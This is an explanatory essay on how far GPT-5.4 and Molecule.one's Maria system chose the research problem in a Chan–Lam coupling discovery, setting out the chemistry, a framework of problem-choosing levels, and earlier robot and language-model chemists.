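# Who chose the research problem in the OpenAI and Molecule.one Chan–Lam discovery

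## The claim, the chemistry and the levels of choosing a research problem

On 17 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published the results of a joint project with Molecule.one, a chemistry company with offices in Warsaw and San Francisco. The two had connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI and automated laboratory. The combined system found that an additive, TEMPO, raises the yield of a difficult version of the Chan–Lam coupling that chemists use in making medicines. The coupling joins a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another.

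Both companies also pointed out that the system had helped decide what to work on. Molecule.one's home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, has the strongest wording, saying that GPT-5.4 and Maria AI "picked the research area, generated proposals, rated them, and ran the experiments". OpenAI's announcement, *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), is more guarded. It says that OpenAI gave the system the goal of improving "one of several important reaction classes", and it credits GPT-5.4 with singling out primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules common in drugs. Together with OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited account of the model's reasoning, the published documents describe a choice shared between people and the system. People's prompts named classes of reaction,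 the system chose a family of molecules and a hypothesis within one of those classes, and chemists steered the work between phases.

Molecule.one sells research partnerships built on Maria, and its home page advertises them. Maria has three parts: Maria AI, a set of chemistry models that work together as an agent; Maria Lab, which runs thousands of very small reactions in parallel; and Maria Data, the lab's collected results. In the joint project, GPT-5.4 wrote the research proposals, and Maria AI turned the chosen ones into laboratory instructions, ran them and sent back the analysed data. The work took three months, from a first prompt on 4 March to 4 June, when the companies showed the result to outside experts. OpenAI calls the workflow "near-autonomous" because chemists made important decisions throughout. The preprint has 22 human authors, 19 from Molecule.one and three from OpenAI.

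### How the Chan–Lam coupling works

A coupling reaction joins two molecules by forming a new bond between them, usually using a metal catalyst, which takes part in the reaction and is then restored, so it can react again. Drug chemists value these reactions because they can build a molecule from two ready-made halves, then swap one half for another. They can test only molecules they can make or obtain, so an unreliable coupling leaves some possible medicines untested.

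The Chan–Lam coupling is named after Dominic Chan and Patrick Lam, who described it in papers of 1998. It joins a boronic acid, a molecule in which a carbon atom carries a boron group, to a molecule with a hydrogen atom on nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. Copper removes the boron and the hydrogen and links the two halves directly, forming a carbon–nitrogen bond when the partner is a nitrogen compound. In the project's preprint, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues list the reaction's attractions: it can run at room temperature, it tolerates air and moisture, and copper is cheap and has low toxicity.

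The copper starts each cycle as copper(II), a copper atom that has lost two electrons. It binds the nitrogen partner and takes the carbon group from the boron, a step that chemists call transmetalation. The carbon and nitrogen, now on the same metal, bond to each other and leave as the product. Each half brings a pair of electrons to the copper, but a single bond needs only one pair. The copper keeps the surplus and ends the cycle as copper(I). It cannot start another cycle until an oxidant takes electrons from it, so slow oxidation delays the next cycle. In the comparable palladium reactions, one of the two partners is short of electrons and acts as the oxidant. A Chan–Lam mixture needs an oxidant from outside, and chemists have mostly relied on the oxygen in air.

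### Weak partners and wasted boronic acid

A primary sulfonamide is a molecule that ends in the group SO2NH2. The sulfur and its two oxygens pull away electrons that the nitrogen needs to bond, which makes the sulfonamide a weak coupling partner. The nitrogen also carries two hydrogens, so a molecule that has coupled once can couple again and form an unwanted double product.

Chemists had documented this weakness before the project began. Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model*, searched the literature on Chan–Lam couplings of primary sulfonamides and found 19 examples in 18 papers and patents. The more complex examples came from patents and often used large amounts of copper. The team then ran 3,904 small reactions. In the main screen of 3,072, about 28% yielded less than 10% of the possible product, and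 one in ten gave more than 10% of the double product. The team did find conditions that worked across most of their sulfonamides, though some substrates still coupled poorly. A better coupling would be useful because the older route to the same products uses sulfonyl chlorides, which react with water, and both these and the anilines they combine with may damage DNA. More than a year before GPT-5.4 received its first prompt, a published paper had therefore already described the coupling of primary sulfonamides as useful and hard, so a system that chose this target was choosing a known problem.

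The boronic acid can also be lost through oxidative deboronation, in which an oxidant breaks the bond between carbon and boron and leaves an oxygen atom in the boron's place, forming a phenol. Phenols have a hydrogen on oxygen, which makes them Chan–Lam partners too, so the phenol can couple with a second molecule of boronic acid to form a diaryl ether, using up two molecules of boronic acid in total. Chemists commonly compensate by adding 1.5 to 3 times as many molecules of boronic acid as of the partner.

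These two problems conflict because the copper needs an oxidant, and oxidants attack the boronic acid. Even air carries this risk, since its reaction with copper(I) may leave peroxides behind. A stronger oxidant may restore the copper faster but still lower the yield, because less boronic acid is left to react. The chemist wants something that restores the copper without attacking the boronic acid.

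TEMPO (2,2,6,6-tetramethylpiperidinyloxyl) was a plausible candidate. It is a ring-shaped molecule with an unpaired electron on a nitrogen–oxygen group. Most such molecules react almost at once, but four bulky methyl groups crowd TEMPO's reactive site and make it stable enough to store. It is a mild oxidant, and chemists already combine it with copper to turn alcohols into aldehydes. How it acts in a Chan–Lam coupling is still unclear, as Rzymkowski and colleagues acknowledge.

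### Reading the amounts

Chemists state amounts in a reaction as numbers of molecules relative to one of the starting materials, here the sulfonamide. The supporting information to the preprint has the recipe for a single well of the improved reaction, about half a drop of liquid:

| Ingredient | Amount (micromoles) | Relative to the sulfonamide |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfonamide | 0.4 | 1 equivalent |
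| Boronic acid | 0.516 | 1.29 equivalents |
| TEMPO | 0.8 | 2 equivalents |
| Copper acetate | 0.08 | 20 mol% |

A micromole is a fixed number of molecules, so two equivalents of TEMPO means two molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide. For a catalyst, chemists write the same ratio as a percentage, called the loading. At a copper loading of 20 mol%, there is one copper atom for every five sulfonamide molecules, so each copper atom has to make five molecules of product, on average, to convert them all.

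Yield is the share of the sulfonamide that becomes the desired product. If this well finished with 0.1 micromoles of product, the yield would be 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 25%. The boronic acid exceeds the sulfonamide by only 0.116 micromoles, so a full yield is impossible if side reactions consume more than about 22% of it. Because a few good wells can raise an average, Rzymkowski and colleagues also calculate the hit rate, which is the share of reactions with an estimated yield above 30%.

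### Presented problems and found problems

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, both at the University of Chicago, began to separate problems that a person is given from problems that a person has to find. Their 1971 paper, which Csikszentmihalyi later reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), bases the distinction on how much of the problem is clear at the start, how much of the method is known, and how far people agree on what a good solution would be. In a presented problem all of this is known, and the solver only has to follow the right steps. In a discovered problem, which later writers usually call a found problem, nobody has yet formulated the question, and the method and the standard of success are also unknown. The two are ends of a continuum, and most real work falls somewhere between them.

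Their evidence came from an art school study that Keith Sawyer describes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each of 31 students had an hour to draw a still life of objects chosen from the same 27. About half chose quickly and spent the hour carrying out a plan. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Experts then judged the drawings without knowing how the students had worked. Students who had explored more scored higher on originality but not on craftsmanship.

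This small study of young men learning to draw is not evidence about chemistry, but its design is instructive. The researchers had fixed the task, the objects, the materials and the hour, so any problem a student found was within one that they had presented.

Csikszentmihalyi later applied the distinction to software written by Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics. The software could reproduce famous discoveries within minutes, including the elliptical paths of the planets and the synthesis of urea, and Simon concluded that creativity was fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. Tycho Brahe and Friedrich Wöhler had to work out which information mattered, whereas the software was given both the information and the method. The same objection can be raised against any claim that a machine has made a discovery, and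 answering it requires a record of what people supplied at the start.

### Six levels of choice

A continuum has no marked points between its ends, and "the problem" in a chemistry project consists of decisions at several levels, so it helps to separate six of them. In an invented example, Ewa, a new doctoral student in a university laboratory, is going to work on amide formation, a reaction that joins a carboxylic acid to an amine.

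| Level | What someone has to decide | Ewa's project |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The field of work | Better ways to make drug molecules |
| Reaction class | The type of reaction | Amide formation |
| Aim | What would count as an improvement | Less chemical waste |
| Substrate class | The family of starting materials | Bulky amines, which react slowly |
| Hypothesis | What change should help, and why | Water disables the catalyst, so a drying agent should help |
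| Experimental design | Which reactions to run | Six amines, with and without the drying agent, at two temperatures: 24 vials |

The laboratory's funder chose the research area before Ewa arrived. Her supervisor suggested amide formation and asked for less waste. Ewa then read for a month, noticed that the cleaner methods fail with bulky amines, guessed why and planned the vials. If a visitor asks who chose the problem, the supervisor may say "I gave it to her" and Ewa may say "I found it myself". Both are right, because they are referring to different rows of the table.

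A decision high in the table limits the ones below it without settling them. Choosing amide formation still leaves hundreds of families of amines to choose from, and choosing one family still leaves room for many hypotheses. People also don't always work from top to bottom. After seeing Ewa's first plan, the supervisor might tell her to keep the bulky amines and look for a different change to the conditions. Ewa would still have chosen the amines, but the supervisor would have fixed that choice and sent her back to the level of the hypothesis.

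Much of the disagreement about the Chan–Lam project comes from terms that do not specify which level of the research problem they refer to. Molecule.one's "research area" could mean medicinal chemistry, the Chan–Lam coupling or the coupling of primary sulfonamides, and the claim is much bigger if it means medicinal chemistry than if it means the coupling of primary sulfonamides. "Open-ended" is ambiguous in the same way. Stan Jastrzębski, in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, calls the goal "intentionally broad", but the goal as he states it already names the Chan–Lam coupling, so it was broad only from the substrate class downwards.

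Deciding which proposals to test is separate from all six levels. Suppose Ewa brings four plans to the weekly group meeting and the laboratory has the resources to test only one. The supervisor came up with none of them but decides which one becomes an experiment. In the Chan–Lam project, people and the system shared this decision. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, using prompts in which people had set criteria such as tractability and novelty. Chemists read only the small group ranked highest, could reject any of them, and chose four for the laboratory. The TEMPO proposal, OAI-M1-03, was one of the four.

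## Robot chemists that searched a space people had defined, 2004 to 2023

In the two decades before chemists connected language models to laboratories, the best-known robot chemists ran a closed loop. Software picked an experiment, a robot carried it out, and the result guided the next pick, often for days without human intervention. These machines made thousands of decisions, but nearly all concerned the lowest levels of choosing a problem (the experimental design and sometimes the hypothesis), because people had settled the higher levels before the loop began.

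### How closed-loop optimisation works

People first define a space X, the set of all experiments that the robot may run. Each point x in X is one complete recipe. They also define a score f(x), often the yield. Nobody knows f in advance, and the only way to find f(x) for a recipe is to run it. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts f for every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
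2. A selection rule combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number and picks the recipe with the highest.
3. The robot runs that recipe and measures the score.
4. The software adds the result to the data and refits the model.

The uncertainty matters because a rule based only on predictions would stay close to its first good result. Chemists usually call this method Bayesian optimisation when the model's predictions are probabilities.

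Suppose a chemist wants the best yield from a copper-catalysed coupling and allows two variables, temperature (40, 60 or 80 °C) and copper loading (5, 10 or 20 mol%). X then contains nine recipes. A crude model predicts that a recipe will give the same yield as the nearest tested recipe in the table below, or the average if several are equally near. It assigns 10 percentage points of uncertainty for each step up, down or sideways to the nearest tested recipe. The rule picks the recipe with the highest sum of predicted yield and uncertainty.

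| | 5 mol% copper | 10 mol% copper | 20 mol% copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 10% (start) | not run | not run |
| 60 °C | not run | 45% (round 3) | 40% (start) |
| 80 °C | 35% (round 2) | 55% (round 1) | 62% (round 3) |

The chemist starts the loop with two recipes, which yield 10% and 40%. The recipe with the highest total is now 80 °C with 10 mol%, two steps from the 40% result (40 + 20 = 60). The robot runs it and gets 55%. In the second round, 80 °C with 5 mol% has the highest total (55 + 10 = 65), but it yields only 35%. Two recipes then tie at 57.5, so the robot runs both, and one reaches 62%. No untested recipe now has a total above 50, and the loop stops after six of the nine experiments.

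The winning recipe is in the corner of the table, with the highest temperature and the most copper. A chemist would suspect at once that 90 °C might do better. The loop cannot try 90 °C, because 90 °C is not in X, and for the same reason it cannot change the solvent or add TEMPO. In symbols, it looks for

x* = argmax f(x), for x in X,

which means the member of X with the highest score. Every step takes X and f as given. A cleverer model might find x* in four experiments instead of six, but it would find the same recipe. And if copper turned out to be too expensive, the loop would still prefer 20 mol%, since f has no term for cost.

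Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021) ran one of these loops on a palladium coupling and concluded that the most critical part was the first step, defining a "meaningful, broad, and unbiased" set of variables.

### Hypotheses inside a set field

A closed loop can also test hypotheses instead of raising a yield. Ross King, a computer scientist at Aberystwyth in Wales, led a group that built a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics, described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King and colleagues, 2004). The group gave the robot a logical model of one pathway, which yeast uses to make a group of amino acids, and the robot had to work out which gene did which job. It used yeast strains that were each missing one gene. Such a strain may stop growing until it gets a chemical it can no longer make, so the chemicals that restore growth are clues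 to what the missing gene does.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the work as a "rediscovery task", one whose answers biologists already knew. It says that 8 of the pathway's 16 genes gave usable strains and 9 of its 22 chemicals were available. The robot's main freedom was in choosing the next experiment. Its strategy was competitive with people's, and it cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. In Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004), King said, "We have handed control of the experiment over to the robot," but also spoke of "the problems we set for the robot".

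The group's next machine, Adam, worked on questions its builders believed were open. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, applied it to "orphan" enzymes, which yeast seems to have but whose genes are unknown. The team gave Adam a model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, a database of genes and proteins, and the software for forming hypotheses, designing tests and judging results. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth media.

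Each of Adam's hypotheses was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. To test one, Adam took a yeast strain without the gene, added selected chemicals to its food and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. A different response counted as evidence for the hypothesis. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 12 with no earlier evidence passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Adam had proposed three genes for one enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The team purified the proteins from these genes and confirmed all three hypotheses with direct tests, which may settle a 50-year-old puzzle.

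Six of the other hypotheses were right but already known. Adam had classed those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. King and colleagues froze the database in October 2006, according to their *Supporting Online Material*. The team reasonably treated the six as a check that the method worked. The six also show that Adam's open questions came from gaps in its database.

King and colleagues considered the objection that Adam's discoveries were "implicit in the formulation of the problem", which is close to Csikszentmihalyi's complaint about Herbert Simon's software. They agreed that the knowledge was "of a modest kind" but denied that it was trivial. The objection is too strong if it means that people already had the answers, since the experiments could have refuted any of the 20 hypotheses, and two fell short of significance. But it is right that people had defined the questions.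 Adam could propose a gene that no biologist had connected with an enzyme, but it could not decide that some other feature of yeast was more interesting.

### Better recipes from a fixed list

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Liverpool, describes a search closer to the two-variable example, but with ten variables. The robot moved freely around a laboratory and looked for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It weighed the solid catalyst, dispensed liquids, lit the samples and measured the gas. It worked for 172 of 192 hours, according to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

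The team had chosen the goal, a starting polymer catalyst and the possible additives, which Chemistry World lists as three dyes, two surfactants and three salts. The search algorithm decided which mixtures to try. If each of ten variables had only five settings, there would be almost 9.8 million combinations, far too many to run one by one. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones, partly by leaving out additives that reduced activity. Burger (2020) described the aim in a doctoral thesis on the project, *A mobile robotic researcher*, as automating the researcher completely "during the experiment". That wording is accurate, because the team had chosen photocatalysis and the additives before the experiment began.

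The score can be more demanding than one yield. Chemists often tune a reaction on one or two pairs of molecules and later find that the recipe fails on others. Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*, wanted a recipe that would work widely. The Suzuki coupling uses palladium to join two carbon atoms, one of which carries a boron group at the start. They scored a set of conditions c by its average yield over a set S of substrate pairs:

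f(c) = (1/|S|) × Σ y(s, c), summed over every pair s in S.

Here y(s, c) is the yield of pair s under conditions c, and |S| is the number of pairs. With 11 pairs, measuring f once takes 11 reactions. The team therefore used the model to predict individual yields and fill in those it had not measured. The selection rule chose the conditions most likely to beat the best so far, then the pair whose yield under those conditions was most uncertain.

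Most of the narrowing took place before the loop started. Software did some of it, using criteria that people set for what to keep. The team listed about 5,400 halides that a laboratory could buy, used clustering software to pick 54 representative ones, and combined these with 54 boron compounds to define 2,688 possible products. Another algorithm picked 11 pairs whose products were as different from each other as possible. For the conditions, the chemists chose three solvents, two bases, two temperatures and seven catalysts. After the first tests they dropped three catalysts, two because they behaved like others and one because it performed badly. That left 11 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 528 reactions.

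After five rounds, the team tried the best conditions on 20 new pairs, chosen to be unlike the original 11. Chemists had studied the reaction for decades, and laboratories around the world were using a recipe from 2009. That recipe gave an average yield of 21% on the new pairs, while the team's conditions gave 46%. The team regards a 10% yield as the practical minimum for isolating a compound, and the number of products above it rose from 11 to 19.

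The winning recipe used the solvent, base and temperature that were most common in earlier papers, and only its catalyst was different. The model ranked the most common recipe in the literature third. The loop provided a fair comparison of familiar recipes across many molecules, which chemists had lacked partly because they seldom publish failures.

### A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of target compounds, and it searched on its own for ways to make them (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, 2023).

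The researchers drew the list from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that were predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and were missing from the main database of crystals known from experiments. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, kept to families that were easy to handle, such as oxides and phosphates, and removed compositions that appeared in two large collections of known materials. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. The researchers took the 57 whose ingredients were readily available. A program did much of the filtering, using limits that people had set.

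For each target, models trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials. If none gave a yield above 50%, a second algorithm looked for a better route. It recorded which pairs of substances had reacted and avoided intermediates that left little energy to drive the last step. This raised the yield of one calcium iron phosphate by about 70%. A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the paper's corrected count, made 36 of the 57 targets. The models' initial recipes produced 30 of these.

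The original A-Lab paper counted 41 successes among 58 targets and presented the materials as new. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days of publication and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton for a full reanalysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

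One problem was how A-Lab identified the powders. It measured how each sample scattered X-rays and fitted the pattern to candidate structures, and Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that it had done this at a "completely novice human level". The other problem was that the calculations behind the predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. A compound predicted to be new and ordered may therefore be a known, disordered one, and the critics thought this likely for two thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could do a better analysis but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

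In an *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had mistakenly been in the training data. They rechecked the remaining 40 successes by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so they were answering a different question from their critics. Their results support the claim that A-Lab can often make a compound on its list, but the paper no longer claims that the compounds were discoveries. Judging whether a target was worth making, or had already been made, was up to the people who compiled the list, and A-Lab had no step for reconsidering those judgments.

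### A search for any reaction at all

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow had already built a robot with a more open goal. *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2018) describes how it mixed chemicals and looked for any sign that they had reacted, rather than for a particular product or a higher yield.

The chemists chose 18 reactive molecules of varied structure and had the robot combine them two or three at a time. This gives 153 possible pairs and 816 possible trios, or 969 mixtures in total. Each mixture had the same solvent, equal amounts of its ingredients and two hours to react, and the robot could run up to 36 a day. Software then compared the spectrum of each mixture with the sum of its ingredients' spectra, which should match if nothing has reacted. An expert chemist had sorted 72 mixtures into reactive and unreactive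 ones, and a classifier trained on these agreed with the chemist on 86% of the mixtures left out of its training.

The loop began with 90 random mixtures. A second model then estimated how likely each remaining mixture was to react, the robot ran the most likely ones, and the software updated the model. In simulations that replayed the robot's results, the model predicted reactivity with more than 80% accuracy after using results from slightly over a tenth of the mixtures.

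Chemists followed up some of the reactive mixtures by hand, purified the products and worked out their structures. They reported four new reactions, with yields between 18% and 28%. One produced a chlorocyanonitrone, a class of compound that nobody had described. The group compared the four with about 3.5 million known reactions by how closely the products resemble their starting materials. All four were among the 10% with the least resemblance, and one was in the lowest 1%.

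Unlike the others, this goal left the product open. A chemist has to name a product before optimising its yield, but reactivity can be scored without one, so the search could lead to a compound that nobody had in mind. No one had asked how to make a chlorocyanonitrone before the robot mixed its ingredients. By Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's standard, that part of the problem was found rather than presented.

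People had still chosen the 18 chemicals, and the robot could not try a nineteenth, just as 90 °C was out of reach in the two-variable example. They had also set the standard of success through the 72 labels. That standard was low, because a mixture that decomposes into something useless also changes its spectrum. A chemist had to tell the interesting reactions from the dull ones.

The model narrowed the search further. It described each mixture as a row of 18 ones and zeros, showing which chemicals were present, with no information about their structures. The type of model that the group used, linear discriminant analysis, in effect gives each chemical a weight and adds up the weights of those in the mixture:

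score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈,

where x is 1 if the chemical is present and 0 if it is not. Mixtures of generally reactive chemicals score highly. Two sluggish chemicals that react only with each other would score low and wait until late in the search, although a chemist might find that reaction the most surprising of all.

Credit for the four reactions was ambiguous from the start. Chemistry World credited the robot in its headline, *AI robot tests, predicts and even discovers reactions*, but credited the team in the article. The robot and its software detected that the mixtures reacted, and the chemists decided which ones to pursue and identified the products.

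## Language-model chemists that were handed a task, 2023 to early 2026

The robot chemists of the previous two decades could not start until people had written down every allowed experiment and how to score it. From 2023, a chemist could state the goal in a sentence. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, could turn that sentence into a plan, look up missing facts, write code for the instruments and read the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the model's connection to tools, rather than its fluency, as the important change. Engineers call the combination of model and tools an agent.

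An agent has to fill in whatever its user leaves out, so how much it decides depends on how the request is worded. Several teams have published their requests.

### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, described one of the first agents for chemistry, which later took the name Coscientist. The three worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. At the centre of their agent was OpenAI's GPT-4, which could issue four kinds of command: search the web, run a piece of code, consult the instrument manuals, or carry out an experiment. Other parts of the system executed each command and added the result to the text that the model was working from. The model then read the longer text and wrote its next command. If h is the text so far, a the command and o the result, each turn of the loop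 is

h → h + a + o.

The user's request is only the first entry in h. Later choices also depend on web pages and error messages that the user never saw.

The loop lets the agent fix its own mistakes. In one run, Coscientist had to use a heater-shaker released after GPT-4's training data ended, and it got the module's name wrong in its code. It consulted the manual, corrected the name and ran the protocol successfully.

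Some of the requests were very short, such as "Synthesize ibuprofen." For that one, Coscientist searched the web, found a published route and correctly identified its first step, a reaction between isobutylbenzene and acetic anhydride. The work began with a molecule the user had named, whereas a chemist who develops methods starts with a reaction and looks for molecules on which to improve it.

The main laboratory test left Coscientist less to decide. Boiko and colleagues asked for two known palladium reactions, a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling, which joins a carbon ring to an alkyne. They filled a plate with the possible ingredients, including several halides, two catalysts and two bases. Coscientist looked up the conditions, picked ingredients from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures.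 In some runs Coscientist chose bromobenzene because it is less toxic than the iodides, and in others it chose a more reactive iodide. It had sensible reasons for these decisions, but they concerned only how to carry out a textbook reaction.

The team also made a much broader request, for a new anticancer drug. Coscientist read about current trends, selected a biological target, requested a molecular scaffold to act on it and tried to plan a synthesis. So by April 2023 an agent could already go from a request that specified only an area and an aim to a particular compound, although nobody made this compound in the laboratory or tested whether it worked.

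*ChemCrow* (2023) describes a similar agent from the same months, with a wider set of 18 tools, including literature search, prediction of molecular and reaction properties, and a link to a robotic synthesis platform. Its 14 test cases ranged from making target molecules to finding molecules that act like a known one. Its developers presented it as an assistant for expert chemists and a simpler way for beginners to get started, so the user was meant to supply the question.

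### Co-Scientist: hypotheses on request

Google's Co-Scientist, a separate system from the similarly named Carnegie Mellon agent, was built to produce hypotheses rather than to run instruments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that all use Google's Gemini model. One generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks a winner. Each debate raises the winner's Elo rating and lowers the loser's, as in chess. Another agent combines or rewrites the leading ideas, which then enter the tournament. The ratings rose as the system spent more time on a goal, but they are based on the model's own judgments and don't measure whether the hypotheses are true.

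The paper prints one research goal in full. It begins "Develop a novel hypothesis for the key factor or process which causes ALS", the disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The scientist specified that the cause should involve phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups) of a protein in the nuclear pore, the gateway to the cell's nucleus, and asked for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. This supplied about half of the hypothesis, the kind of chemical change and where it happens, and left Co-Scientist to propose the particular protein and the chain of events leading to disease.

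Other goals left more for the system to decide. The team wanted existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In an initial survey, they limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. Cancer specialists then reviewed its 30 best suggestions for the leukaemia and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already had limited success in a clinical trial in patients with the disease.

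The team next asked the system for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a dish, and gave it no expert feedback. Specialists picked three from its ranked list, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of control cells without leukaemia took 180 nanomolar.

The written proposal for KIRA6 had predicted, more specifically, that the drug would work especially well in leukaemia cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation, and it named the MOLM-13 cell line as the target. MOLM-13 cells needed 1,750 nanomolar, almost ten times as much as the control cells. Co-Scientist had picked a drug worth testing, but the experiment went against its reason for picking it. A hit in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a system understood the problem it had chosen.

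In a project on liver fibrosis, or scarring, people chose the disease and asked specifically for epigenetic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. Specialists selected three of the proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue.

The microbiology test used a question that a group at Imperial College London had already answered. The group had worked out how certain pieces of mobile DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist how the same elements come to exist in so many species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements use tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This matched the group's unpublished finding. The match is good evidence that the system could produce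 a hypothesis when given a question. But the group had supplied a question they knew was answerable and interesting, and finding such a question is a large part of choosing a research problem.

### Robin: a prompt with a blank for the disease

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, left the middle levels even more open. Robin is an agent system from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Its prompts are templates with a blank for a disease name. One is a request for "proposals for cell culture assays that can evaluate drugs to treat" whatever disease the user enters. An assay is a laboratory test that measures one effect, such as how fast cells grow.

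The team gave Robin a disease to work on: dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in richer countries. Robin reviewed 151 papers, then proposed and ranked ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. The top-ranked mechanism was a failure of phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away debris. Robin then read about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might speed up phagocytosis.

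To rank the drugs, a second language model compared them two at a time. Robin turned these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A candidate with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The software estimates the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and Robin sampled 300 of them for lists this long.

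Drug experts had compared some of Robin's candidates, and another language model turned their preferences into instructions for the judge. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. The choice between Robin's ideas was therefore partly a human one, even though no person had to make it each time.

The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because it already had them. A compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin then recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a new list of drugs, and the team tested ten more. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin's analysis put the increase at 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found 1.75-fold. Both analyses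 found an increase, but the gap is a reason to be careful when a system evaluates its own results.

Ghareeb and colleagues traced the idea of using Y-27632 to a single paper in Robin's literature search, which had shown that the compound improves phagocytosis in cells from human donors. They say nobody had proposed this class of drug for dry macular degeneration on those grounds, so the new part was the link between the published effect and the disease.

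Robin also had less freedom over its procedure than the word "agent" suggests. It called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team replaced the version that chose its own steps with a fixed sequence. Robin could still choose what to research within the named disease.

Nature published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on the same day in May 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, an update from FutureHouse (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), reports further tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue.

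### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, came a month before the first Chan–Lam prompt. It dealt with cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists break open bacteria and use the contents to make a protein in a tube. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that models can now propose experiments, learn from the results and "decide what to do next".

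In this project, what came next was always another batch of recipes. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave GPT-5 the objective of minimising the cost per gram of one green fluorescent protein:

cost per gram = cost of the mixture per litre / grams of protein per litre.

The best published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's best recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies that the mixture cost about $1,283 per litre. The 40% saving per gram came from a 23% cheaper mixture and a 27% higher yield. Reaching that result took six months and about 36,000 recipes.

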